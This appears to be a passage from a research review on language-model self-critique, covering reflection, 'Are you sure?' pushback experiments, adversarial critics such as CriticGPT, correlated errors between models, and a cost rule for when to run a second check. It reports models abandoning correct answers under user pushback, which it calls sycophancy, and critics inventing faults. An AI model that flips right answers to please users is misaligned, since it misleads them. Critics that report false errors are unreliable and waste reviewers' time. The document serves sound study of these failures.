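Reflection was more useful as training material than as a way to correct answers. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer, and on solutions that continued to the sixth. Training on the longer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points, almost all of it from better first answers and only 0.3 points from better reflection. Adding more examples in which a wrong answer became right did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

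Still, a few percentage points of accuracy can be a sizeable share of a model's errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. By this estimate, reflection had been removing about a fifth of the errors the model would have made without it.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models handle planted errors differently from their own. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the working of four open reasoning models. On school arithmetic, the three DeepSeek models carried the mistake through to the end of their working but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases.

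Recoveries of this kind almost disappeared when no errors were planted. The model that recovered most often had wrong working but a right final answer on 1.9% of the arithmetic problems, or about 11% of the problems where its working was wrong. One likely reason is that the model wouldn't have made the planted error itself, so the error conflicts with what it would otherwise compute. A model's own error may come from a misreading or a gap in knowledge that is still there when it looks again. Experiments with planted errors therefore probably overestimate how much self-critique would repair in practice.

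### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Stav and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for intrinsic self-critique. They tested five models, including commercial ones, and suggest that a second look helps most when an answer is easier to check than to find. Their clearest example is SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that a long formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values.

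They report repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. The table converts some of these figures to recovery and harm rates. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions, of which only the multiple-choice ones are used here.

| Model and task | First answers right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
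| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH, open answers | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |

Neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one on SAT, so revision could only help, even for Gemini, which started at 97%. On HLE, Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the model had no basis for keeping them when it looked again. The HLE gains for both models, and Gemini's gain on multiple-choice BBEH, were too small to rule out chance.

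The pattern also appeared across the task types in BBEH. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy answers to each type were to verify, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Revision produced negligible gains or losses on tasks that needed little reasoning and offered little to verify, such as recommending films.

A model can also replace good answers for no reason when it takes a second look. In the word game Codenames, where one player gives a clue to several target words, Haiku changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. The other four models did slightly better with revision, so the problem seems specific to Haiku on this task.

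These experiments compare revision with a single first answer. They don't test whether the same extra computation would be better used to answer the question several times and take the most common answer. They also leave out long-form writing, where an answer can be partly right and a revision can improve one sentence while damaging another.

### "Are you sure?"

Users can also trigger a second look by expressing doubt. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested this on 200 maths and reasoning questions, replying to each first answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" and nothing else. The researchers work for TELUS Digital, a company that sells AI services.

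| Model | First answers right (of 200) | "Are you sure?": repaired / spoiled | "You are wrong!": repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 11 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 11 / 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 18 / 14 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after being asked "Are you sure?". Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by that question but lost 71% of its right answers after being told "You are wrong!". Gemini 3 Pro's break-even point was 95% with "Are you sure?" and 81% with "You are wrong!". Its first accuracy was 84.5%, so "Are you sure?" helped slightly and "You are wrong!" hurt slightly. With only 200 questions, these small differences could be chance, but the other two models' large losses could not.

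Saadat and Nemzer interpret the losses as sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate. Sycophancy can develop when training rewards answers that people like. But if people mostly object when they have spotted a mistake, a model should take their objections seriously. In this experiment, the objection followed every answer, right or wrong, so it did not indicate whether the answer was wrong, and the models had no way of knowing that.

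In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026; neither is the Huang or Zhang discussed above) separate the effect of an objection from the effect of asking again. They replayed a question and an answer to eleven commercial models, added a line of pushback, and requested the answer again. The control version omitted only the pushback, so any difference between the two results is due to the pushback.

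On 240 moral questions, the models that changed their verdicts most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that changed them most when a user only disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. Most models changed their verdicts far more on questions they had answered inconsistently across attempts. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts even on those, but the questions had no agreed right answer, so the result can't show whether it was right to keep them.

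Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions, where Huang and Zhang could check which changes were improvements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. It showed numerical work in 15% of replies in the control and in 70% to 91% after four of the six polite lines of pushback. Between 85% and 94% of those reworked replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated an opposite opinion fairly confidently, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

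A model is sometimes less willing to change an answer when it can see the working, whether or not the answer is correct. Sonnet 4.6 kept a right answer more often when Huang and Zhang gave it the full derivation than when it saw only the result. A derivation with an error in it also made the model less likely to give up a wrong answer. Under two lines of pushback, it corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned the correct one in 6% and 4%. At either pair of rates, routine challenges would lower accuracy if more than about 90% of the model's answers were right to begin with. The experiment used only 21 sets of problem conditions, and the effect of showing a correct derivation was uncertain on new problems.

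Whether a model abandons a correct answer also depends on the subject. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible arguments for wrong ones. The models changed their answers more often on professional law, security studies and moral disputes than on mathematics. In law, a model often can't settle an objection by recalculating, so a persuasive objection may be more likely to change its answer.

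### What is left to repair in strong models

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the lower its harm rate must be for revision to improve its overall accuracy. With a recovery rate of 35%, a model that is right 90% of the time gains from revision only if its harm rate is below 3.9%. At 95% accuracy the limit is 1.8%, and at 99% it is 0.35%. If the recovery rate is only 10%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's on the open BBEH questions, the limit at 99% accuracy is 0.1%, or one right answer spoiled in a thousand.

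Revision can lower accuracy even when it spoils only a small share of right answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one of the two models whose item-by-item records Zhang checked, first got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 right ones (2.5%), so accuracy fell slightly. About half of its first attempts hit the limit on reasoning length, so the result might differ if the model had room to finish.

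A model with high first accuracy can still improve when it checks its answers. In Zhang's results, two other reasoning models with first accuracies of 87% and 89% gained 3.1 and 1.6 points on GSM8K, and a third went from 95.5% to 95.9%. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 97% to 100% on SAT. These gains are small in absolute terms because few of the first answers were wrong.

A model's average accuracy can also be misleading, because even strong models are often wrong on hard questions. Revising only the answers to those questions could help even when revising every answer would hurt on average, because the model's initial accuracy on them is much lower. Zhang trained gates to decide whether to revise each answer, with mixed results.

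Whether revision helps also depends on which errors are counted. In the main medical comparison by Wu and colleagues, the best system made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases. If revision repaired 35% of those errors, it would reduce the total only if it introduced such errors into fewer than about 1% of the other cases. We can't infer from a maths benchmark whether it would stay below that rate.

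There is little evidence on the newest commercial models. Huang and Zhang tested recent ones, but they studied pushback from users, and most of the models ran with little or no reasoning. Their comparisons between models also leave out GPT-6 Astra. The strongest model for which Stav and colleagues counted repaired and spoiled answers is Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have surpassed. Its results suggest that routine self-critique helps a strong model only slightly at best, unless the model can check the answer step by step.

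A developer would need a large test to show that revision is safe for a very accurate model. If the model has 99% accuracy and a recovery rate of 35%, the developer would have to show that the harm rate is below 0.35%. Even if revision spoiled no right answers in the test, the developer would need about 850 right answers to be 95% confident of that. Many of the experiments described here had fewer, including Saadat and Nemzer's, which tested each model on 200 questions.

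## What an adversarial critic finds and what it invents

Models often fail to correct a mistake because they don't notice it. One remedy is an adversarial critic, a model told to look for faults in an answer instead of judging it neutrally. This critic tends to find more real errors, but it also reports more errors in correct answers.

Many details in an answer look slightly suspicious, and a critic needs some threshold for reporting them. An instruction to find faults lowers that threshold but doesn't make the critic better at telling real errors from harmless details. The critic therefore reports real errors it would otherwise have let pass, along with harmless details that looked equally suspicious.

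In the extreme case, a critic has to report at least one fault in every answer. Its recall and false-alarm rate are then both 100%, and its precision equals the base rate of wrong answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 950 of its 1,000 reports concern correct answers. A critic must therefore be able to report nothing. Stav and colleagues allowed this in one of their prompts, which asked for a strict, sceptical critic but told the model not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to write "No errors found" if it found none.

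Whether a critique's wording presupposes an error also matters. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) compared critiques with and without a statement that the model had judged incorrectly before. Without that statement, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 gave up a correct answer. The comparison used only 20 correct answers per model, so it could easily have missed a 5% or 10% rate of giving up correct answers.

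### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and ranked several critiques of it, and OpenAI then trained the model to write critiques they would rank highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

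CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. One task was to write a function that opens files only inside a particular directory. CriticGPT correctly identified a security hole, since the code would also accept another directory whose name began the same way. But the same critique faulted the function for only reading files, although the task didn't require writing them.

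Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could adjust this trade-off with a system that scored 28 candidate critiques of each answer for quality and added a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus led the system to select longer critiques, which covered more of the real problems but contained more false ones. The researchers did not know what size of bonus was best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments achieved a better trade-off than the model alone because they deleted many of its false claims.

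CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a contractor had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In the other 76%, the critique did not reveal a serious problem. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The critic was finding errors that people had missed, though some contractors may have believed a false critique.

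On hard competition problems, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between a working program and a broken one. The critic was an early version, and the contractors couldn't run the code.

### Correct work that critics reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Including correct programs let them measure false alarms directly. They asked five models, which could not run the code, whether each program met its description. In the simplest version, the models answered only yes or no. In the fullest version, they also had to explain any rejection and supply a fix. The table gives the results for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks.

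| Model | Recall, yes/no only | False alarms, yes/no only | Recall, with reasons and fix | False alarms, with reasons and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 26.2% | 100% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% | 26.2% | 99.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% | 25.6% | 94.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% | 35.9% | 95.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 57.3% | 93.9% | 84.1% |

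With the fuller prompt, GPT-4o caught the 4 buggy programs it had been missing but also rejected an additional 77 correct programs. If only 5% of programs were buggy, switching to the fuller prompt would lower its precision from about 16% to 7%. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the extra rejections probably came from the prompt's wording rather than from more careful reasoning.

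Most of the invented faults sounded serious. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons behind 4,190 false rejections and found that 48% claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without naming an input that would produce a wrong result. Another 14% cited a requirement missing from the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so ignoring them would have removed few of the false reports.

Some task descriptions may be vague enough that a program labeled correct fails under one reasonable reading. That could explain part of the high false-alarm rate on the yes/no question, but not why GPT-4o's rate nearly tripled when only the prompt changed. Newer models may do better.

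People then have to spend time on the false reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently stopped rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Critics can also be too lenient. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models would notice false premises in requests for recommendations. On average, they objected to 0.55% of the sound requests but caught only 49.45% of the flawed ones. If 5% of the items it checked were flawed, a critic with these rates would be right in about 83% of its objections and miss about half the flawed items. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tested seven models on 639 pairs of sound and flawed questions about images, found that models that caught more of the flawed questions could also raise more false alarms.

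In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics could agree with the first model's answer, and they endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of models that mark answers during training, found that these models also tend towards acceptance. But it cites one maths verifier that erred in the other direction, accepting 2% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

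Models can differ widely in how often they find fault with correct work. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested models on 15 correct database queries. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model called 7 of them defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 5 defective, and OpenAI's o3-mini called none defective. The sample is too small to rank the models, but a designer can't assume that a critic will be harsh or lenient, and has to measure its false-alarm rate with the prompt and task it will be used for.

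Invented faults should do the most damage on easy tasks, where nearly every first answer is right. *The self-critique paradox* (2025), a blog post by the data company Snorkel AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on easy visual tasks fell from 98.1% to 56.9% after five rounds of critique and revision. That drop is based on 8 tasks, and the gains reported on hard tasks are based on 3. The company sorted the tasks by the model's first scores, so the easy ones had almost no room to improve and the hard ones, which started at 0%, could not get worse. Part of the contrast would therefore appear even if critique changed answers at random. Jin and Chen's results are much stronger evidence that critics invent faults.

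### What makes a critic independent

A critic is independent of an answer to the extent that its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the answer, and two critics are independent of each other in the same sense. If each critic misses 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 16% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second critic catches nothing new. Designers try to increase independence by starting a fresh session, using a different model, withholding information from the critic or giving it outside evidence.

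Song's comparison of reviewers from different developers across 900 review sessions gives some idea of how much the first three achieve. Of the planted errors that either of two fresh Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average. The overlap between a fresh session and one in the original conversation was 60%, so there is no clear sign that removing the conversation changed which errors Claude noticed. Changing the model had more effect. The overlap was 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Claude and the lightest Gemini model, although a weak reviewer lowers the overlap partly by finding fewer errors.

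This helps explain why Claude and GPT-5.4 together caught 14 percentage points more of the planted errors than two Claude reviews did (95% confidence interval about 7 to 22 points). The mixed pair caught only about 4 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference that could be chance. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%. Adding a Gemini model as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58%.

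These comparisons used each reviewer's first run, which was Claude's best. Its three runs caught 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all three runs, mixed pairs caught 45% to 57% of errors and Claude pairs caught 30% to 43%, so mixed pairs kept their advantage, but both totals were often lower. The percentages exclude false findings, which also add up over two reviews.

In a single-author preprint, Song acknowledges problems with the study's records beyond the missing raw output. In the run that Song excluded, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so a model may not have written them. Song also dropped 14 failed calls. A separate check on public data from older models found no detectable difference in recall between mixed and same-model pairs.

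A different model has its own gaps in knowledge. Song used keywords to pick out 187 false findings by the outside models, out of 1,995, that seemed to come from such gaps. In 136 of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because its training had not covered that feature or tool. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on tutorials but worse on code, perhaps because Claude had written the code and was familiar with its conventions. Each category had only ten pieces, and Song did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

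Withholding information from a critic can stop it from adopting someone else's view. In an earlier pilot by Song, reviewers who could see previous conclusions confirmed them. Hiding the original request made little difference to GPT-5.4 and may have helped the Gemini models slightly. But a critic may need the withheld information. In the valacyclovir case, a checker that saw the dose but not the patient's creatinine clearance would be unable to detect the overdose.

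### Different models, same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

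Suppose a second model answers the question itself and compares its answer with the first model's. At the 60% rate, the two would disagree on only 40% of the questions that both got wrong. On the rest, their wrong answers would match, and the system might present the match to the user as confirmation.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a stronger critic can therefore improve recall while reducing the benefit of using a different model. The researchers also used one model's answers to mark the others, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct.

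Some of this agreement may reflect tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key, and the models are older than those in use now. Open-ended answers also leave more ways to be wrong. But in Song's experiment, where reviewers wrote free text, their combined findings also covered less than they would have if the reviewers' misses were unrelated.

### Why more rounds can add noise

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second review helps when the first misses half the errors, using Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 30 pieces. In one version, the first reviewer asked questions after its review, a separate session answered them as the author, and a new reviewer read the exchange before reviewing the piece. In another, the second reviewer saw only the piece. The table gives the average number of findings per piece, with both rounds combined.

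| Procedure | Planted errors found (of 5) | Repeats of those errors | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 30% |
| Second review after questions and answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 20% |
| Second review of the piece alone | 3.1 | 5.6 | 9.7 | 17% |

The version with questions and answers raised recall by 8 percentage points and false findings by 62%. Its second round found at least one new planted error in only half the pieces.

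Song attributes the noise to "false positive pressure", meaning that a reviewer who has run out of real errors invents some. This can't be the whole explanation, since the reviewer who saw only the piece didn't know about the first round and still added the most false findings. A simpler one is that the second reviewer was about as unreliable as the first. When it reports a real error that the first had already found, the combined list gains nothing, but its false findings still lengthen the list, so precision would fall even if both reviewers were equally good.

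In a pilot, the exchange of questions and answers led some reviewers to criticise the author's answers instead of the piece. In one case, three of four new findings were about the answers. Telling reviewers to use the answers only for reference reduced false findings slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. As in Song's other experiments, some of the "false" findings may be real flaws that nobody planted.

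If the system also revises the answer after each round, errors can accumulate. A critic that makes 10% of right answers wrong each round and fixes no wrong ones would reduce 98% accuracy to about 58% after five rounds, close to what Snorkel AI reported.

Repetition is less risky if the system averages verdicts instead of collecting findings. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pairs of attempts at computer tasks, one successful and one failed. The successful attempt got the higher score 74.7% of the time when the model scored each attempt once, and 77.4% when 16 scores were averaged. The gain may have been small because averaging reduces random errors but not errors the model makes every time.

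### Checks that can be run or looked up

A second opinion can be wrong for the same reason as the first, but the result of running a program does not depend on what any model believes. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 model agents, including some told to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist.

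An adversarial critic can therefore be a useful source of suspicions if something else checks which ones are right. The imaginary critic that checked 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, made 135 reports, of which 40 were correct. If a lookup confirmed 95% of the correct reports and rejected 90% of the false ones, 38 correct reports and about 10 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 30% to 80%, but the lookup would also reject two correct reports.

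Jin and Chen tested a version of this idea. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, their system ran both on a set of tests. It overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or broke something, and upheld it if the original failed and the fix passed. On HumanEval, this cut the average false-alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3%, while four of the five models missed 1 to 2 percentage points more of the buggy programs. However, the system used the benchmark's own tests, and a developer with tests that good would have less need for a critic.

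Designers can also require critics to make claims that someone can check. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), each critique must come with a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer. The critique counts only if a verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. *CriticAL* (2024) applied a similar rule to statistical models, requiring the critic to express each objection as a summary statistic. In one example, a critic without this rule led to irrelevant variables, such as county and soil, being added.

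An answer can pass a check and still be wrong, because the check may not cover the error. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a researcher's account of developing economic theory with language models, warns that a numerical check can confirm a false claim if it runs with only one set of random numbers. It also warns that a false step can go undetected if both the model that proposes a proof and the model that attacks it accept the step.

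Some mistakes produce no error signal. In *CRITICTOOL* (2025), models corrected their own mistakes more often when a tool rejected their input and returned an error message. When they chose the wrong tool but gave it valid input, they got no error message and the mistake was harder to notice. Similarly, a checker that looks up valacyclovir for shingles without considering kidney function will find the standard adult dose, and nothing will indicate that it is too high for a patient with reduced kidney function.

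## Deciding which queries get a second pass

A second pass is worth running if the errors it prevents would cost more, on average, than the pass itself and the false alarms it raises. To turn this into a rule, let *p* be the chance that the first answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the pass finds and fixes an error if there is one, and *L* the loss that the fix averts. The average benefit is then *p* × *d* × *L*. If the answer is right, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, the pass raises a false alarm with probability *f*, and each false alarm costs *F*. The pass also has a fixed cost, *C*, for the computation and the wait. It is worth running when

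*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* + *C*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which to run it:

*p\** = (*fF* + *C*) / (*dL* + *fF*)

Suppose a pass fixes half of all errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound answers. Running the pass counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each false alarm as a loss of 50. If an error would be a loss of 10,000 units, the threshold error rate is 6/5,005, or about 0.12%, so the pass is worth running even if only one answer in 800 is wrong. If an error would be a loss of 20 units, the threshold is 6/15, or 40%. The table shows how these two thresholds move when one number changes.

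| Change to the example | Threshold if an error costs 20 | Threshold if an error costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.12% |
| The pass is free | 33% | 0.10% |
| It fixes a quarter of errors instead of half | 60% | 0.24% |
| It raises false alarms on 1% of sound answers | 14% | 0.03% |
| A false alarm costs as much as an error | 25% | 17% |

The last row describes a system that revises silently, so a false alarm replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A false alarm then does as much harm as an uncaught error, and the threshold at high stakes rises from 0.12% to 17%. If the cost of the pass is negligible, the threshold becomes *f*/(*d* + *f*), which doesn't depend on *L*. This is the earlier break-even point for revision, stated as an error rate. High stakes therefore justify a second pass only if its false alarms do little harm, for example when a lookup filters them out or a person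 can dismiss them.

### Chow's rule and the value of information

Chow's rule, from 1970, is a similar rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, so the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. The penalty for declining can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). The rule for second passes becomes Chow's rule if the pass fixes every error and never raises a false alarm, because the threshold is then *C*/*L*.

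Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule isn't appropriate when confidence scores are only estimates from data. A language model's confidence scores are always estimates of this kind.

In decision theory, information has value only if it can change what someone does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to software agents that act on stored facts. In the paper's example, an agent saved a shipping address sixty days ago. Although the address is equally likely to be wrong in either case, the agent can reasonably use it without checking to send routine documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

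Their mathematics also implies that a check can be useless when the stakes are very low or very high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, a check is right 90% of the time, and not sending the parcel costs 10. If the check reports a problem, the chance of a wrong address rises to 50%. The expected loss from sending the parcel is still below 10 if losing it would cost less than 20, so the agent should send it anyway. If the check confirms the address, the chance of an error falls to about 1.2%. The expected loss from sending is still above 10 if losing the parcel would cost more than 820, so the agent should hold it back anyway. The check can therefore affect the decision only when a lost parcel would cost between 20 and 820. For a chatbot, holding the parcel back is like declining to answer or referring the user to an expert, which is sometimes better than another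 check.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to decide when an agent should interrupt its user with a question. Simpler systems ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, whatever the stakes. The paper's rule compares the expected gain from asking with the mental effort it requires of the user. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives on tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking.

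### Questions to ask about a query

Nobody can estimate six quantities precisely for every query. But the two thresholds in the example differ by a factor of more than 300, so rough answers to a few questions will often settle the matter:

1. How bad would an error be, and could the user undo it?
2. How likely is an error?
3. Can this critic detect this kind of error?
4. Is there outside evidence it can consult?
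5. Will someone else check the answer anyway?

The subject of a query gives a first idea of the stakes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, includes a rubric that counts medical treatment, legal jeopardy and financial decisions over $10,000 or 20% of a person's assets as high stakes, and entertainment choices as low. A model uses the rubric to rate conversations for another purpose, but a gate could use a similar list. The gate would need to account for more than the subject, because a question about the history of penicillin is medical but mostly harmless, while a request for a short script can lead to permanent data loss.

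The best guide to how likely an error is is the model's error rate on similar queries. Given Barbonus and colleagues' results on kidney function, a system could give dosing questions a second pass when creatinine clearance is low, which is a more informative signal than the model's average accuracy.

A likely error doesn't justify a second pass if the critic can't fix it. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied systems that send hard cases from one model to a more expensive one. They proved that the best rule is to call the second model only if its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. Suppose the first model has a 50% chance of being right on one question and 80% on another, and the second model has 50% and 99%. A gate based only on the first model's confidence would send the second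 model the question where it adds nothing and hold back the one where it would help. Jitkrittum and colleagues found this kind of failure when the second model is a specialist, good at some inputs and poor at others, as most critics are.

Outside evidence makes errors easier to find, and it can limit false alarms if the critic can report that the evidence doesn't settle the question. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a prototype that checks spoken legal and clinical claims against a set of rules and returns "not covered" by default. Versions that committed to more verdicts caught more contradictions but made more serious errors. Its developers suggest that this trade-off might be acceptable in a training tool but not in a tool for drivers or patients. They wrote the test claims themselves, so real speech may be harder to check. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*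 (2026) points out that the cheapest available checker isn't always the right one.

A later check by someone else reduces *L* because it stops some errors before they reach anyone. If a pharmacist would catch 90% of overdoses, the average loss from an overdose falls from 10,000 to 1,000, and the threshold rises from 0.12% to about 1.2%. With 5% of answers wrong, the second pass would still be worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist stays as careful as before, but a pharmacist who knows that software has already checked a dose may be less careful.

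### Four queries

The table applies the rule to four imaginary queries. The chances and costs are guesses, and only their rough size matters. Each cost is given as a multiple of the cost of a routine second pass.

| Query | Planned check | *p* | *d* | *f* | *L* | *F* | *C* | Threshold | Run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: "Write a script to rename my holiday photos by date and time" | Run the script on copies | 10% | 80% | 2% | 500 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% | Yes |
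| Medicine: "One side of my father's face has dropped and he can't lift his arm" | The same model revises its answer | 0.5% | 50% | 1% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 2.2% | No |
| Law: "I lost a civil case in US federal court. How long do I have to appeal?" | Look up the court rules | 5% | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 50 | 2 | 0.05% | Yes |
| Finance: "Will interest rates fall next year, or should I fix my mortgage now?" | The same model argues against its answer | 50% | 0% | 20% | 2,000 | 50 | 1 | Over 100% | No |

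The photo script could erase pictures, though it looks like the least important of the four. It would give two photos taken in the same second the same name, and on a Mac or Linux computer, Python's basic rename function replaces an existing file without warning. The user might not notice the missing pictures for years. Running the script on a few copies, including two with the same time, would reveal the problem in seconds.

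The father's symptoms suggest a stroke, and the right answer is to call an ambulance immediately. No query in the table has higher stakes, but a chatbot will almost certainly get this one right, and a second pass can only delay or weaken the advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all the emergencies, its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of cases. The chance of an error on a description of ketoacidosis would be far above 2.2%, so a check with a realistic chance of catching it would be worth the delay.

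In the legal query, the usual deadline for an appeal is 30 days, but it is 60 if the US government is a party. If a chatbot told someone with a 30-day deadline that they had 60 days, they could lose their appeal. The rules are public, so a lookup should find the error. Having the same model silently revise its answer from memory instead would be a mistake. If revision fixed 10% of errors and made 5% of right answers wrong, it would reduce errors only when the first answer had more than about a 33% chance of being wrong.

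The mortgage question involves a lot of money, but nobody can look up next year's interest rates. A critic could argue fluently against whatever the model predicted without making the prediction any more accurate. A better first answer would state that rates are hard to predict, then compare the cost of each mortgage if they rose or fell. A calculator could check that comparison.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

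Some answers are more likely to be wrong than others, and a gate needs some sign of which ones are doubtful. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and widely spread probabilities suggest uncertainty. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation if the developer has access to them. But the spread can reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts, since a model may give similar probabilities to "once a day" and "every 24 hours", which mean the same dose.

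A gate can also ask the model to state its confidence, which works without access to token probabilities. Studies disagree on how far to trust the stated confidence. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, cite some that found reasonable calibration and others that found systematic overconfidence, and note that small models' scores can be almost uninformative. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) cites evidence that a stated probability can be better than token probabilities when those have degraded.

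Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Hambrick and colleagues often got a different dose when they repeated a prompt, which would have been a useful warning. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping the answers by meaning. If *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*, or the probability the model gives that group, the semantic entropy is

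*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

If ten answers all mean 1 gram once a day, *H* is zero however they are worded. If five mean once a day and five mean three times a day, *H* is about 0.69.

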